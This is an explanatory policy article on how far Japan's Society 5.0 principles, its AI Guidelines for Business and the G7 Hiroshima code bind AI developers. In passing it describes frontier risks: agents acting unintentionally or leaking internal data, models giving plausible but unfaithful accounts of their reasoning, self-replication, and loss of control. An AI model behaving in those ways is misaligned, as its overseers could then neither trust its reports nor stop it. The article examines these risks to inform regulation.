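# What Japan's Society 5.0 and Korea's human-centered AI standards require of developers

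## Society 5.0, human-centered AI and what counts as a requirement

Human-centered AI is the idea that artificial intelligence should serve human dignity and support human judgment. Japan and South Korea have both made it central to their AI policy. Japan did so first through Society 5.0, an official vision of the country's future that dates from 2016, and then in AI principles the government adopted in March 2019. Korea's government issued ethics standards for human-centered AI in 2020. Those standards had no legal force, and Korea did not pass a statute on AI until December 2024.

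In the founding Japanese texts, the government asks companies to write their own AI principles and follow them, but it attaches no consequence to ignoring the request.

### Where Society 5.0 came from

The term "Society 5.0" comes from Japan's fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved on 22 January 2016. The Cabinet Office's page *Society 5.0* numbers the earlier stages of society as hunting (1.0), farming (2.0), industry (3.0) and information (4.0). It describes the fifth as a "human-centered society" that would combine economic growth with solving social problems by closely integrating cyberspace and physical space.

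Society 5.0 joins physical space and cyberspace through data. *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023), from Japan's education and science ministry, MEXT, describes collecting data about the physical world and storing it in cyberspace, for instance on supercomputers. The Cabinet Office goes further and wants a digital twin, a working computer model, of every element of society. Planners would redesign a business or a town in the model and then make the same changes in the real one.

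The *Report on The 5th Science and Technology Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2015) compares Society 5.0 with Germany's Industry 4.0, the United States' Advanced Manufacturing Partnership and Made in China 2025, competing programs that apply information technology to manufacturing. Japan has a falling birth rate and an aging population, and its plan also covers health care, transport, finance and public services. The report calls the result a "super smart society", in which people get the goods and services they need, in the amount and at the moment they need them, whatever their age, sex, region or language, and robots and AI work alongside them. Ministries would first develop eleven systems, with energy, intelligent transport and manufacturing at the core, and connect them step by step. Japan would then export the systems that had proved successful.

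The chapter's one real warning is that cyberattacks can do more damage as cyberspace and the real world become more tightly linked, so the drafters wanted engineers to build security in from the planning stage. They also promised deregulation, along with work on privacy and on the responsibility of manufacturers and service providers.

So "human-centered" entered Japanese policy as part of a plan for growth. The government wrote Society 5.0 into its basic economic and fiscal policy the same year, according to Hitachi Hyoron's *Society 5.0*. In this policy, AI developers appear mostly as people the state wants to help.

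Society 5.0 is no longer the leading theme of Japan's science and technology plans. The sixth plan, of March 2021, restated it as a society that is sustainable, resilient against threats and able to offer each person their own kind of well-being. In the seventh plan, the Cabinet Office's *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), which the cabinet approved on 27 March 2026, the government keeps Society 5.0 in mind but puts a strong economy and national security first. The summary in *7th Basic Plan for the Promotion of Science and Technology* (2026), from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, lists the new priorities as basic research, growth through innovation and economic security. The AI principles that grew out of Society 5.0 are still listed as active in *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies.

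### The Social Principles of 2019

A 25-member council chaired by Osamu Sudoh, a professor at the University of Tokyo, prepared the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* for Japan's Cabinet Office. The vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony Computer Science Laboratories and led a task force on AI principles at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The other members included people from NTT Data, Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Yahoo Japan, as well as academics, a law-firm partner and a board member of the Japan Medical Association. Companies affected by the principles helped write them, which may partly explain why the principles require so little of companies.

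The council gave its principles a broad scope. It declined to define AI and applied them to "highly complex information systems in general".

The council starts with three values. The first is dignity, which means that AI should remain a tool. The council rejects a society in which people depend too heavily on AI, or in which somebody uses it to control human behavior for the sake of efficiency. The second, diversity and inclusion, means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. The third, sustainability, covers creating new businesses, narrowing social disparities and addressing climate change. The council derived seven principles from these values, and they mostly call for work by schools, ministries and lawmakers. The right-hand column below lists what could apply to a developer.

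| Principle | What the council wants | What could fall to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI respects constitutional and international human rights; people decide for themselves how to use it | Share responsibility for consequences, "depending on the nature of the problem"; make systems easy to use |
| Education and literacy | Everyone can learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science | Master the technology; also study business models, social science and ethics |
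| Privacy protection | Use of personal data does not harm freedom, dignity or equality | Build in ways to ensure accuracy and legitimacy, and let individuals take a real part in managing their data |
| Ensuring security | Society weighs benefits against risks and avoids relying on a few AI systems | Contribute to research on assessing and reducing risk; manage cybersecurity |
| Fair competition | No country or company exploits dominance in AI to collect data unfairly | Refrain from abusing a dominant position |
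| Fairness, accountability and transparency | AI does not discriminate without justification | Explain when AI is in use, how it obtains and uses data, and what steps ensure appropriate results |
| Innovation | Data and researchers cross borders; the government removes rules that get in the way | Help develop methods for confirming quality and reliability |

The most concrete item concerns explanations, but the council asked only for "appropriate" ones, case by case, depending on the application. A developer could not tell from this which systems need an explanation or how detailed it should be.

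Besides, the council wrote the seven principles for society, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies", rather than for developers. Developers and business operators get a separate two-sentence section. The council writes there that they "should establish and comply with" principles for developing and using AI, based on the values and social principles already set out. It then hopes for a quick international consensus, with countries sharing results in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". That phrase describes the international talks, not the Social Principles themselves. The Social Principles lack force because no statute backs them, and the OECD accordingly registers them as non-binding.

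Developers are therefore asked only to write some principles and follow them. The council set no deadline or minimum content. It did not ask companies to publish their principles or keep records that would let an outsider check whether they had followed them, and it appointed nobody to check. Two years later, an expert group at the economy ministry (METI) loosened the request further in *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021). The group interpreted the passage to mean that a company's own principles need not cover all seven, since fair competition and innovation are mainly the state's responsibility.

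### What companies made of it

Business liked the vocabulary, and in February 2019, a month before the government adopted the Social Principles, the business federation Keidanren published five principles of its own. *AI Utilization Strategy* (2019) commits the federation to using AI to achieve Society 5.0, to diversity and inclusion, to companies and social systems that are ready for AI, to AI of trusted quality, and to better public understanding. Keidanren told companies to develop ethics education, internal rules and data policies, and to see this framework "as a competitive strength, not a cost". The one obligation it described was to use AI, which it called "an obligation for companies and humankind as a whole".

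Keidanren was less supportive of outside control. It preferred to handle liability through agreements between the parties, backed by better insurance. METI's expert group quotes the full Japanese text, in which the federation calls it inappropriate for the government to hold all AI users accountable regardless of the scale and social impact of their use, because that might discourage use. The group also quotes Keidanren's June 2020 comments on the European Commission's plans for AI regulation, which asked authorities not to "unduly seek" information that gives a company its competitive edge, such as algorithms or the details of data sets. Companies have a fair interest in protecting their trade secrets, but an inspector who can see neither the algorithm nor the data has to trust much of what the company says.

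The slogan had wide and lasting support. A joint statement of October 2019, posted on the website of the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan (ACCJ), called on the Japanese and US governments to work with business on human-centered principles that would build trust and speed adoption. In 2023 Keidanren was still urging Japan to follow "the philosophy of human-centric AI".

*Initiatives for AI Ethics*, by Nakata, Araki and colleagues (2020), describes how the computer maker Fujitsu, where they worked, developed its AI principles. The company had sold AI under a "Human Centric" label since 2015. In March 2019, the same month as the Social Principles, it announced the Fujitsu Group AI Commitment. It based the commitment on the work of AI4People, a European expert forum that it had helped to found. AI4People had compared six existing sets of AI principles and reduced them to five: AI should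 do good, avoid harm, respect human autonomy, treat people justly and be explainable. Fujitsu's staff drew a grid with those five principles along one side and the company's stakeholders along the other, and worked out promises to fill it. The company promised to provide value to customers and society, to strive for human-centric AI and a sustainable society, to support people's own decision making, and to emphasize transparency and accountability.

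The wording is strong on human oversight, since people "always have the right to make the final decisions", but weaker on checking. AI4People's idea of explanation includes letting third parties carry out audits and inspections. In Nakata and colleagues' account, the matching Fujitsu promise is to give sufficient information about AI decisions and keep failures from recurring, but it leaves out the audits. They describe the commitment as a set of promises, "not concrete solutions", concede that the company cannot yet meet all of its goals, and leave the rules for day-to-day decisions to be written later.

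Fujitsu had more to report by the time JEITA (2022), the electronics industry's association, collected its members' accounts of their work on AI ethics. The company listed an AI ethics and governance office, a committee of outside experts whose reviews go to the board of directors, and an internal working group that discusses human rights concerns during development. Panasonic had a committee that runs ethics risk checks at development sites, and Toshiba had quality assurance guidelines for its AI systems. Ricoh had a policy of four short points, one of them about creating new value for customers. The companies' own descriptions show that these offices and committees exist, but not whether any of them ever stopped a product.

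METI's group reports that members of an industry body promoting AI tried to turn the principles into in-house rules and concluded that they needed more practical guidance in between. Companies wanted that guidance, but some also feared that a checklist would become a de facto obligation, regardless of any note about its legal status.

The expert group largely sided with them. It recommended non-binding guidelines and judged that Japan had no need "at the moment" for binding requirements across all uses of AI. It acknowledged that companies might have too little incentive to use voluntary guidance, so it suggested extra points in public procurement for firms that respect AI principles. It also acknowledged that the government would know only roughly who was using the guidance, perhaps from a survey. Finally, it relayed a warning that when nobody can tell whose negligence caused the damage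 from an AI system, the victims may receive no compensation.

*Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, from NBR, a US institute for research on Asia, argues that people mistake the Japanese system for "hands-off" regulation, when close cooperation between government and industry and a strong sense of social accountability make it effective. The spread of company principles after 2019 fits that account. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because publishing principles is easier than following them, and the Social Principles gave no outsider the job of checking whether companies did.

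### Telling a requirement from a slogan

The Social Principles are soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and checklists that a government issues without legal force. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are another example, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls "non-binding soft law." Hard law consists of duties that a statute or decree imposes. A duty without a penalty can still be hard law, which matters in both countries. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, contains no penalties.

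It also matters which company a duty falls on, because a rule that binds only one of the companies involved may miss the one that could have prevented the harm. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, separates AI developers, which develop AI and provide it, from AI deployers, which offer products or services using somebody else's AI. A laboratory that trains a language model and sells access to it is a developer, while a firm that builds a loan-screening service on that model is a deployer. METI's group noted that in Japan different companies often supply the data, the model, the computing environment and the final service. It also heard the complaint that it is unfair to hold a supplier responsible for what a business customer does with a sound product.

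Five questions help to separate a requirement from a slogan:

1. Whom does the text bind? An appeal to "stakeholders" binds nobody in particular.
2. What act does it require? "Respect dignity" is an aim; "tell users that they are dealing with an AI" is an act.
3. What evidence must the company keep? Without records, nobody can establish afterwards what it did.
4. Who checks? It may be a regulator, an outside auditor, a customer or only the company itself.
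5. What follows from failure? The range runs from a fine or an order to stop, through bad publicity, to nothing.

The answers place each text or clause in one of four categories. The strongest is a duty with a sanction. The second is a duty without one, where a company that ignores it breaks the law but faces no penalty under that law. The third is a voluntary checklist, which sets out definite steps that a company may choose whether to follow. The weakest is a declaration, which only states aims.

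The Social Principles are only a declaration and do not bind any company. They call for developers to write principles and follow them, but do not cover evidence, checking or failure. Fujitsu's commitment is not legally binding either, although the company later set up more governance measures than anyone had demanded.

A text can move between these places without a change in wording. Nakata and colleagues point out that in September 2018 the Canadian government began requiring companies that wanted to sell it AI to comply with AI ethics criteria. The criteria are voluntary for these suppliers only in that they can give up the contract. METI's idea of extra procurement points would have gently pushed Japanese companies in the same direction.

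### Frontier models and their risks

Human-centered principles apply to a hiring tool as much as to the most powerful systems, but the powerful ones raise dangers of their own. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. That limit moves, so lawmakers who want a fixed line often measure the computation that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.) For a standard language model a common rule of thumb is

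training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 10^26 FLOP. Korea's AI Basic Act uses that figure as the threshold for its safety duties. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, since a better training method can yield a more capable model from the same amount of arithmetic.

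Three kinds of frontier risk matter here. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or make weapons. The second is loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. The third is a serious accident, in which nobody intends harm and people can still correct or stop the system, but it fails in a way that kills people or disables something many depend on.

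The Social Principles address accidents most directly. Under the security principle, the council acknowledged that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks, and it asked society for research on assessing and reducing risk. On misuse, it wanted policy makers and managers to understand that people may abuse AI on purpose, and it warned against using AI to manipulate other people's decisions. It wrote nothing about weapons. On loss of control, it only expressed concern about over-dependence and said that people must decide for themselves how to use AI. This is advice to users, and the council did not ask developers to test whether operators can shut a system down.

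The dates explain much of this. In 2021, METI's group defined "AI" as weak AI, which handles particular tasks, and above all as machine learning. It was considering rules for facial recognition, recruitment software and self-driving cars, and its preference for guidelines and existing sector rules was at least defensible for such products. It did not consider whether this approach would also suit a general-purpose model that could help an attacker break into a power grid.

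## Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

In April 2024, the economy ministry (METI) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications merged three older sets of guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, which gave more practical guidance to companies that had found the Social Principles too abstract. Version 1.1 followed in March 2025, and the current text, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), is dated 31 March 2026. It keeps Society 5.0 as the goal and the three values of 2019 as its philosophy, but it is far more specific than the Social Principles about what a developer should do.

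The guidelines are still soft law. The only consequence the ministries mention is that a company may suffer "opportunity losses" if society judges its efforts inadequate.

### Developers, providers and business users

The ministries sort businesses into three roles. An AI developer builds and trains models. An AI provider puts a model into an application, a product or an existing system and offers the result as a service, much like an AI deployer under Korean law. An AI business user uses such a system in its business. One company can hold several roles, and public bodies also count as businesses. The guidelines don't cover people who use AI privately. They also exclude suppliers of training data, because the ministries hold whoever uses the data responsible for it.

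The roles are hard to separate in practice, and version 1.2 changes some of the boundaries between them. The two ministries' *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), a set of slides on the changes, treats a company as both developer and provider if it fine-tunes a model and then sells a system built on it. The developer is responsible for alignment, which is further training to bring a model into line with human intentions and values. The provider is responsible for guardrails and safe prompts around the finished model, and for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers.

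These distinctions partly address the old complaint that a supplier should not be held responsible for what its customer does, but they assign work rather than legal liability. The ministries leave companies to divide responsibility among themselves through contracts and voluntary commitments.

### What the ministries ask of a developer

Version 1.2 has ten common principles. Each company should carry out seven of them itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. Companies should pursue the other three (education, fair competition and innovation) together with the rest of society.

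Some provisions of the AI Guidelines for Business are quite specific. Companies should not build systems intended to manipulate people's decisions or emotions, and they should name a person responsible for accountability. They should also keep logs of how a model was trained and what it produced, though only "to the extent possible", and each company decides how long to keep them. The most common verb phrase in the English translation is "it is important that", which leaves readers unsure whether a given item is a minimum or an aspiration.

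Developers then get a chapter of their own, arranged by stage of work. Regrouped by subject, it comes to this:

| Subject | What a developer should do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect training data properly; handle personal data and intellectual property lawfully; consider access controls; use representative data sets | How to judge whether a data set is representative |
| Performance and testing | Set requirements for expected and unexpected conditions, and for ways to limit harm such as guardrails; check for unfair bias | Which tests to run and what result is good enough |
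| Security | Build security in throughout development; follow new methods of attack | Which measures are "appropriate" |
| Records | Keep work records for later verification; document the development process, data collection, labeling and algorithms | How long to keep them and who may see them |
| Information for others | Tell providers and other stakeholders about foreseeable risks, the safe scope of use, failures, updates and data-collection policies | How much detail to give |

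The item on documentation comes closest to allowing an outside check. Developers should prepare the documents, as far as possible, in a form that third parties can use for validation, though according to a note they need not disclose all of them. A company could prepare excellent documents, show them to no one outside, and still fairly claim to have followed the guidelines.

None of the items for developers in the AI Guidelines for Business calls for checking, before release, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. The ministries rely instead on the Hiroshima code of conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI, which they reprint at the end of the chapter. They define advanced AI as the most advanced systems, without a compute threshold, so a developer decides for itself whether the code applies to it. The ministries only "encourage" developers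 of these systems to refer to the code.

Human-centricity is the first principle on the list and gives the whole policy its name, yet oddly it has no items specific to developers. The ministries' summary table has a dash in that cell. They explain that a dash does not mean doing nothing, and that the common principles still apply.

### From the safety principle to a ticked box

The guidelines are more substantive on safety. The general principle is that companies should avoid damage to the lives, bodies, minds and property of stakeholders. Under that principle, the ministries ask for controllability, meaning that people should be able to control an AI system as necessary, with regular and objective monitoring, in proportion to how severe and how likely the harm is. Companies should also decide in advance how they will respond if a system becomes unsafe.

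In the developer's chapter, this means setting requirements. The developer should specify how the system must perform under expected conditions and what it can achieve under unexpected ones. The developer should also specify methods for minimizing risks, such as losing control of a connected robot. An appendix explains each item further, with specific methods and references to other guidance.

The bottom level is a one-page checklist with nine yes-or-no lines, shared by all three roles. The safety line in the ministries' March 2026 checklist, which exists only in Japanese, is roughly: do you ensure safety, so as not to harm the life, body, property or mind of anyone involved with AI, or the environment? It leaves out control, monitoring and emergency plans, so a developer can tick the box whether it has rehearsed shutting its system down or never considered doing so.

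The checklist condenses the human-centricity principle even more. The full principle covers manipulation, over-reliance on AI, disinformation, access for vulnerable people and environmental impact. The checklist line is only about avoiding violations of human rights guaranteed by the constitution or recognized internationally. Five more lines cover the remaining principles for individual companies. Another is about having policies on AI governance or privacy, and the last is about whether the company has considered a concrete approach to all of this.

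The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) presents the checklist as one step in a sequence. A company reads the guidelines, uses the checklist to confirm what it should be doing, and then uses a separate worksheet to work out how to do it. Before starting the worksheet, it decides who will be responsible for implementation, and it sets a review date for updates. A completed worksheet with a name and a date on it would be decent evidence of what a company had planned. However, each company may adapt the worksheet and pick only the items it considers necessary, and it doesn't have to submit the result to any office.

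A second checklist has twelve lines drawn from the Hiroshima principles. In the April 2024 checklist, the ministries told businesses involved with advanced AI to complete this second checklist as well. The 2026 version drops that note, which was the only direct instruction to the developers of the most powerful systems. The second checklist is now meant for everyone who works with AI, and the outline recommends using it "as necessary".

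### AI agents in version 1.2

The main addition in 2026 concerns AI agents, which the ministries define as AI systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously to achieve a specific goal. The ministries also added a definition of physical AI as systems, such as robots, that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act without human intervention. The slides on the update list new risks for both. An agent may do something nobody intended or send internal data out of the company, and its complexity can make it harder to control. It also gives attackers more ways in because it takes in material from many sources and connects to many outside systems.

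The new precautions differ by role:

- Developers should limit the data an agent handles to what it needs and confirm that a model is authentic, in case someone has tampered with it.
- Providers should build in a way for human judgment to intervene, restrict which tools and systems an agent can reach, and give it appropriately limited permissions.
- Business users should review an agent's operation history regularly and rely on human judgment where an output could cause serious harm.

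Auditing an autonomous system properly depends on being able to explain its decisions. According to a warning to developers in the slides, however, a language model that gives reasons for its actions is generating plausible reasons, not describing its internal decision logic. An agent's own account of its actions is therefore weaker evidence for an auditor than it seems.

The ministries make the provider responsible for the mechanism for human intervention and the business user responsible for using it. This division is open to question because whether an agent reliably stops when told to also depends on how its developer trained it, and the list of agent precautions for developers doesn't cover this.

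All of these precautions are in the appendix. The main text gained the definitions, but the nine general checklist lines keep their April 2024 wording. The checklist page does not mention agents, even though a company using it might have put one in charge of its purchasing.

The ministries also left fuller treatment of "agentic AI", their term for systems that coordinate several agents, for later years. They gave it only a footnote and a remark that it may amplify the risks.

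### The AI Safety Institute's guides

Developers have to look outside the Guidelines for technical detail. Japan set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body. The institute publishes two guides that turn the safety principle into things an engineer can test.

The first is the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, a framework of risk areas and questions for developers and providers to consider when evaluating a system. The institute issued version 1.20 on 7 July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new version extends the framework to agents. It covers the risks of acting autonomously, using outside tools and interacting with an environment, as well as mechanisms that let humans observe and control the system. This is the closest Japan's general guidance comes to treating loss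 of control as an engineering problem. The ministries had published their own text on agents three months earlier.

The companion *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* is at version 1.10, from March 2025. Red teaming means attacking your own system, or hiring someone to attack it, to test whether its safeguards hold. The guide covers what to consider when running such an exercise from an attacker's point of view. It predates the evaluation guide's material on agents by more than a year.

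In March 2026, the communications ministry added security guidelines that cover technical countermeasures against attacks that make a model produce unauthorized outputs or leak confidential information. AISI also offers an evaluation tool and has mapped the AI Guidelines for Business onto the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which helps companies that sell in both countries.

This material gives willing developers substantial guidance. The ministries describe AISI's purposes as considering standards and guidance, surveying evaluation methods, and investigating technologies and cases, but not inspecting companies' models against the guides. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) states that Japan promotes AI safety mainly through soft law, while the need for regulation remains under consideration.

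### A draft code on training data

Training data is the only area where the government has been preparing slightly firmer guidance. Under the AI Guidelines for Business, developers should tell "relevant stakeholders" about their data collection policies, and a footnote describes responding to rights holders' inquiries as desirable. A separate draft code for generative AI companies, based on the AI Promotion Act, is more specific. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, a report from the news agency Kyodo, describes the draft's contents.

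Under the code, companies would publish an overview of the programs they use to gather data online, on their own websites, and would avoid collecting from pirate sites. They would also tell rights holders, on request and under certain conditions, whether particular works were in the training data. Kyodo gives the example of a rights holder who finds AI-generated content online that resembles their work and begins preparing a lawsuit. People who generate works with AI could also request this information. The code would apply to foreign companies that offer services for Japan, which matters because many leading models come from abroad.

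The draft has no penalties, and the government will not seek compulsory disclosure of trade secrets or security information. A company that does not comply would have to explain why, an approach regulators call "comply or explain". This is stronger than a private checklist, but its effect depends on who receives the explanations. Publishing them would let artists and journalists compare companies, and would achieve much more than keeping them in a ministry's files.

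An expert panel had largely approved the draft when Kyodo reported on it in 2026, and the government planned to finalize it "in the near future". Morrison Foerster's list of Japanese AI guidance, which runs through July 2026, does not include a final version.

### Who uses the guidelines

The communications ministry's *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケート・ヒアリングの結果 概要* (February 2025) reports that 79% of companies that answered the government's survey knew of the guidelines. Awareness of guidelines for particular industries was lower, at 70%.

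The 79% deserves some caution. It probably comes from an October 2024 web survey, whose design the ministry described in *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024). The ministry asked three trade associations to send the questionnaire to their members and hoped for about 50 replies. With 50 replies, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The sample was also not random. The ministry chose associations with relatively many AI developers, providers and users among their members, so awareness of the guidelines among Japanese businesses in general is presumably below 79%.

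The ministry recognizes that companies can know about the guidelines without following them, and its stated aim is proper use, not just awareness. The ministry ran another survey in October and November 2025. *AI事業者ガイドラインに関する事業者アンケートの結果 概要* (2026) lists five associations this time, including the newly added AI Governance Association. Its members are not the companies most likely to neglect AI governance. Both surveys rely on companies' reports about themselves.

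The evidence is better for a few large firms. The appendix to version 1.2 has columns describing how ten companies and the city of Kobe manage AI. The companies include Fujitsu, Toshiba, Panasonic and NTT Data, along with two new additions, IBM and Amazon Web Services. According to its column, Amazon is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. Certification requires an outside audit, which is more than the guidelines recommend, but the audit covers the company's management system and not the safety of any particular model.

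Contracts may do more than awareness campaigns to get businesses to follow the guidelines. A customer can write a guideline item, such as a duty to keep records or report failures, into its agreement with a supplier, which makes the item enforceable between them. METI has published a contract checklist for businesses with or without experience of AI. The appendix distinguishes contracts for using a general-purpose service, customizing one and developing something new. It also suggests that the parties agree in advance on what explanations and objective evidence they will need after an accident. But a small firm buying access to a large company's model will rarely be able to negotiate any of these terms.

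The government is also a large customer. In May 2025 it adopted a guideline on buying and using generative AI, written with the AI Guidelines for Business in mind. The procurement guideline is for officials, but it sets out risks for them to consider when they buy, so a vendor that wants the sale will need to answer questions about those risks. This is a milder version of the extra procurement points that METI's expert group suggested in 2021.

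In April 2026, METI published guidance on how existing civil liability rules may apply when AI contributes to a loss. Morrison Foerster notes that the guidance treats AI that assists a human decision differently from AI that users substantially rely on in place of human action. A developer that had disregarded the AI Guidelines for Business might find it harder to persuade a judge that it had taken reasonable care. Ignoring the nonbinding guidelines could therefore plausibly lead to damages, but only after someone has been harmed and has brought a case.

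### A review behind closed doors

The ministries are now revising the list of AI risks in the appendix. The current list has 21 headings, including incorrect and biased outputs, accidents, misuse, unemployment and energy consumption. Loss of control has no heading of its own, although the 2026 update added unintended actions by agents to the explanations.

In August 2026 the ministries set up a nine-member working group to review the list. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), an article on a small Japanese news site, reconstructs the group's work from its charter and official minutes. The chair is Hiroshi Nakagawa, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo. Six of the other members come from companies: Ubie, SoftBank, Rakuten, Tokio Marine, ugo and Deloitte Tohmatsu. The two ministries and AISI act as secretariat.

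The group met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October. It moved from a draft list of risks to a plan for classifying them and a draft statement of basic thinking about AI risk. The secretariat withheld its explanatory papers each time, and the minutes record that members held a discussion but not what they thought. The group reported to the communications ministry's own panel on 30 October, but the ministries also restricted that report to members.

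Under the charter, meetings and papers are open in principle, but the chair or whoever submits a paper can make exceptions, and material can also be withheld to protect somebody's interests. IPA gives no reason on its website for withholding these papers. The article argues that withholding has become the norm, and that the ministries should at least publish an outline of the new list while there is time to comment. That seems right. Early drafts can be misleading, and officials may speak more freely in private, but neither point explains why a list of risks has to stay secret through three meetings. The ministries justify having guidelines instead of a law partly by the range of people who help write them, including consumers and civil society, but outsiders can't contribute to a draft that is withheld from them.

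The ministries plan to publish the updated guidelines in late March 2027. According to 日本時事新聞, the communications ministry concedes that the 2026 material on agents was basic and that officials added it to older text without a proper system. The planned update includes, for each role, measures to minimize an agent's permissions and to stop it when it behaves abnormally.

### Speed, flexibility and the missing inspector

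The ministries say they prefer soft law mainly because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed rules might inhibit innovation. Japan is eager to encourage innovation because its workforce is shrinking. The ministries therefore set goals and let each company decide how to meet them, with more effort expected where the risk is greater.

*AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* (Nagano [永野], 2025), a set of slides by a METI official, describes the guidelines as a "living document" that the ministries update about once or twice a year. In practice they have updated it about once a year, which is more often than most legislatures could revise an AI statute. But the ministries have not always used their freedom to move quickly. They added AI agents to the text only in March 2026, and they plan to take until March 2027 to cover them systematically.

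The guidelines' flexibility also makes them easy to add to. Opening remarks at a November 2025 meeting of METI's panel on the guidelines included a complaint that their content and length had become excessive as they took in debates on related subjects such as intellectual property. The ministries responded with a beginners' manual and a chatbot to help readers find the right passage. The length is a nuisance for a large company with a compliance department, but a small firm may never read beyond the checklist.

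The more serious objection is that companies check their own compliance, and the state imposes no consequences for failing to follow the guidelines. The guidelines go well beyond the Social Principles because they cover identifiable businesses, sometimes call for specific actions, and ask for records. But they are still a voluntary checklist in the sense used earlier, along with a lot of good advice. As METI's expert group foresaw, the government has little more than surveys to find out who uses them.

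Defenders can reply that Japanese companies take official guidance seriously even when it isn't binding. Lawyers advise them to do so. In *日本の AI 法制*, One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) says it is a mistake to assume that companies need do nothing because there is no hard law. It says that the AI Guidelines for Business and a December 2025 guideline under the AI Promotion Act together form the working code of conduct. The Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026), from another law firm, presents the guidelines to clients as part of managing legal and compliance risk. This advice is decent evidence that the guidelines influence large, well-advised companies, but it provides no evidence about other companies. Law firms also have an interest in clients feeling that they need advice.

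Whether concern for reputation can replace inspections depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot insults customers, they notice, the press reports it and the company fixes it. Soft law can work tolerably well there because the feedback is quick and the damage is limited. It is less suited to a frontier model that could help someone attack a power grid. Outsiders cannot see whether the developer tested for that ability, most of the people at risk are not its customers, and the first public sign of a skipped test may be the attack itself. The developer may also be based abroad and care little about its standing with Japanese ministries.

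The argument from speed doesn't really answer this objection. It is a good reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, where it would soon be obsolete, but a much weaker reason to reject a short law requiring developers of the most powerful models to keep records and show them to an inspector, while the ministries continued to revise the detail every year. Such a law would create paperwork and some risk to trade secrets, and officials would need the expertise to understand the records. The Japanese government has not ruled out going further. In July 2026 the cabinet adopted its second AI Basic Plan, which according to One Asia Lawyers Group commits the government to an "active and constant review" of the system, including the AI Promotion Act itself.

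## The Hiroshima code of conduct and the Seoul commitments

Japan and Korea have each hosted a summit that produced voluntary rules for developers of the most advanced AI. Japan held the 2023 presidency of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, and the leaders' summit in Hiroshima that May started talks on generative AI. Those talks produced the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the Japanese ministries reprint in the AI Guidelines for Business. In May 2024, Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two of the 16, Naver and Samsung Electronics, are Korean.

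Both texts are far more specific about frontier risk than Japan's domestic guidance. The G7 named the dangers developers should test for, and the companies in Seoul promised to stop if they could not control the risks. But no outside body is responsible for checking whether companies follow either text.

### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to take eleven actions. The G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the code in October 2023, in a statement about managing AI's risks while "keeping humankind at the center".

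| Action | What the G7 asks of a developer |
|---|---|
| 1. Reduce risks throughout development | Test at several checkpoints, using internal and independent external testers; document data sets, processes and decisions |
| 2. Watch for problems after release | Monitor for incidents and misuse; consider rewards for people who report flaws |
| 3. Publish capabilities and limits | Issue a transparency report for each significant new release, including evaluation details and red-teaming results |
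| 4. Share information | Tell other developers and public authorities about incidents and dangerous capabilities, as appropriate |
| 5. Adopt governance policies | Write, disclose and update risk management policies; train staff in them |
| 6. Invest in security | Protect model weights (the model's parameters) from outsiders and insiders |
| 7. Make AI content identifiable | Use watermarks or similar methods where technically feasible |
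| 8. Prioritize safety research | Fund and share work on reducing risks |
| 9. Address the world's greatest challenges | Develop AI for problems such as climate change, health and education |
| 10. Support technical standards | Help write international standards and use them where appropriate |
| 11. Look after data | Manage data quality; protect personal data and intellectual property |

Action 3 is probably the most demanding. A developer that followed it fully would publish red-teaming results with every significant new model release, so outsiders could see what the attackers managed to do.

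Under action 1, the G7 lists risks for developers to consider when they design their tests. A model might make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It might interfere with critical infrastructure, copy itself or train other models. The list also covers discrimination, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Developers only have to consider these risks "as appropriate", but the list is much better than a checklist line about ensuring safety.

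Of the risks listed in the G7 code, self-replication is the closest to loss of control. None of the eleven actions is about human oversight, which is an odd gap in a code where the G7 tells developers to respect "human-centricity".

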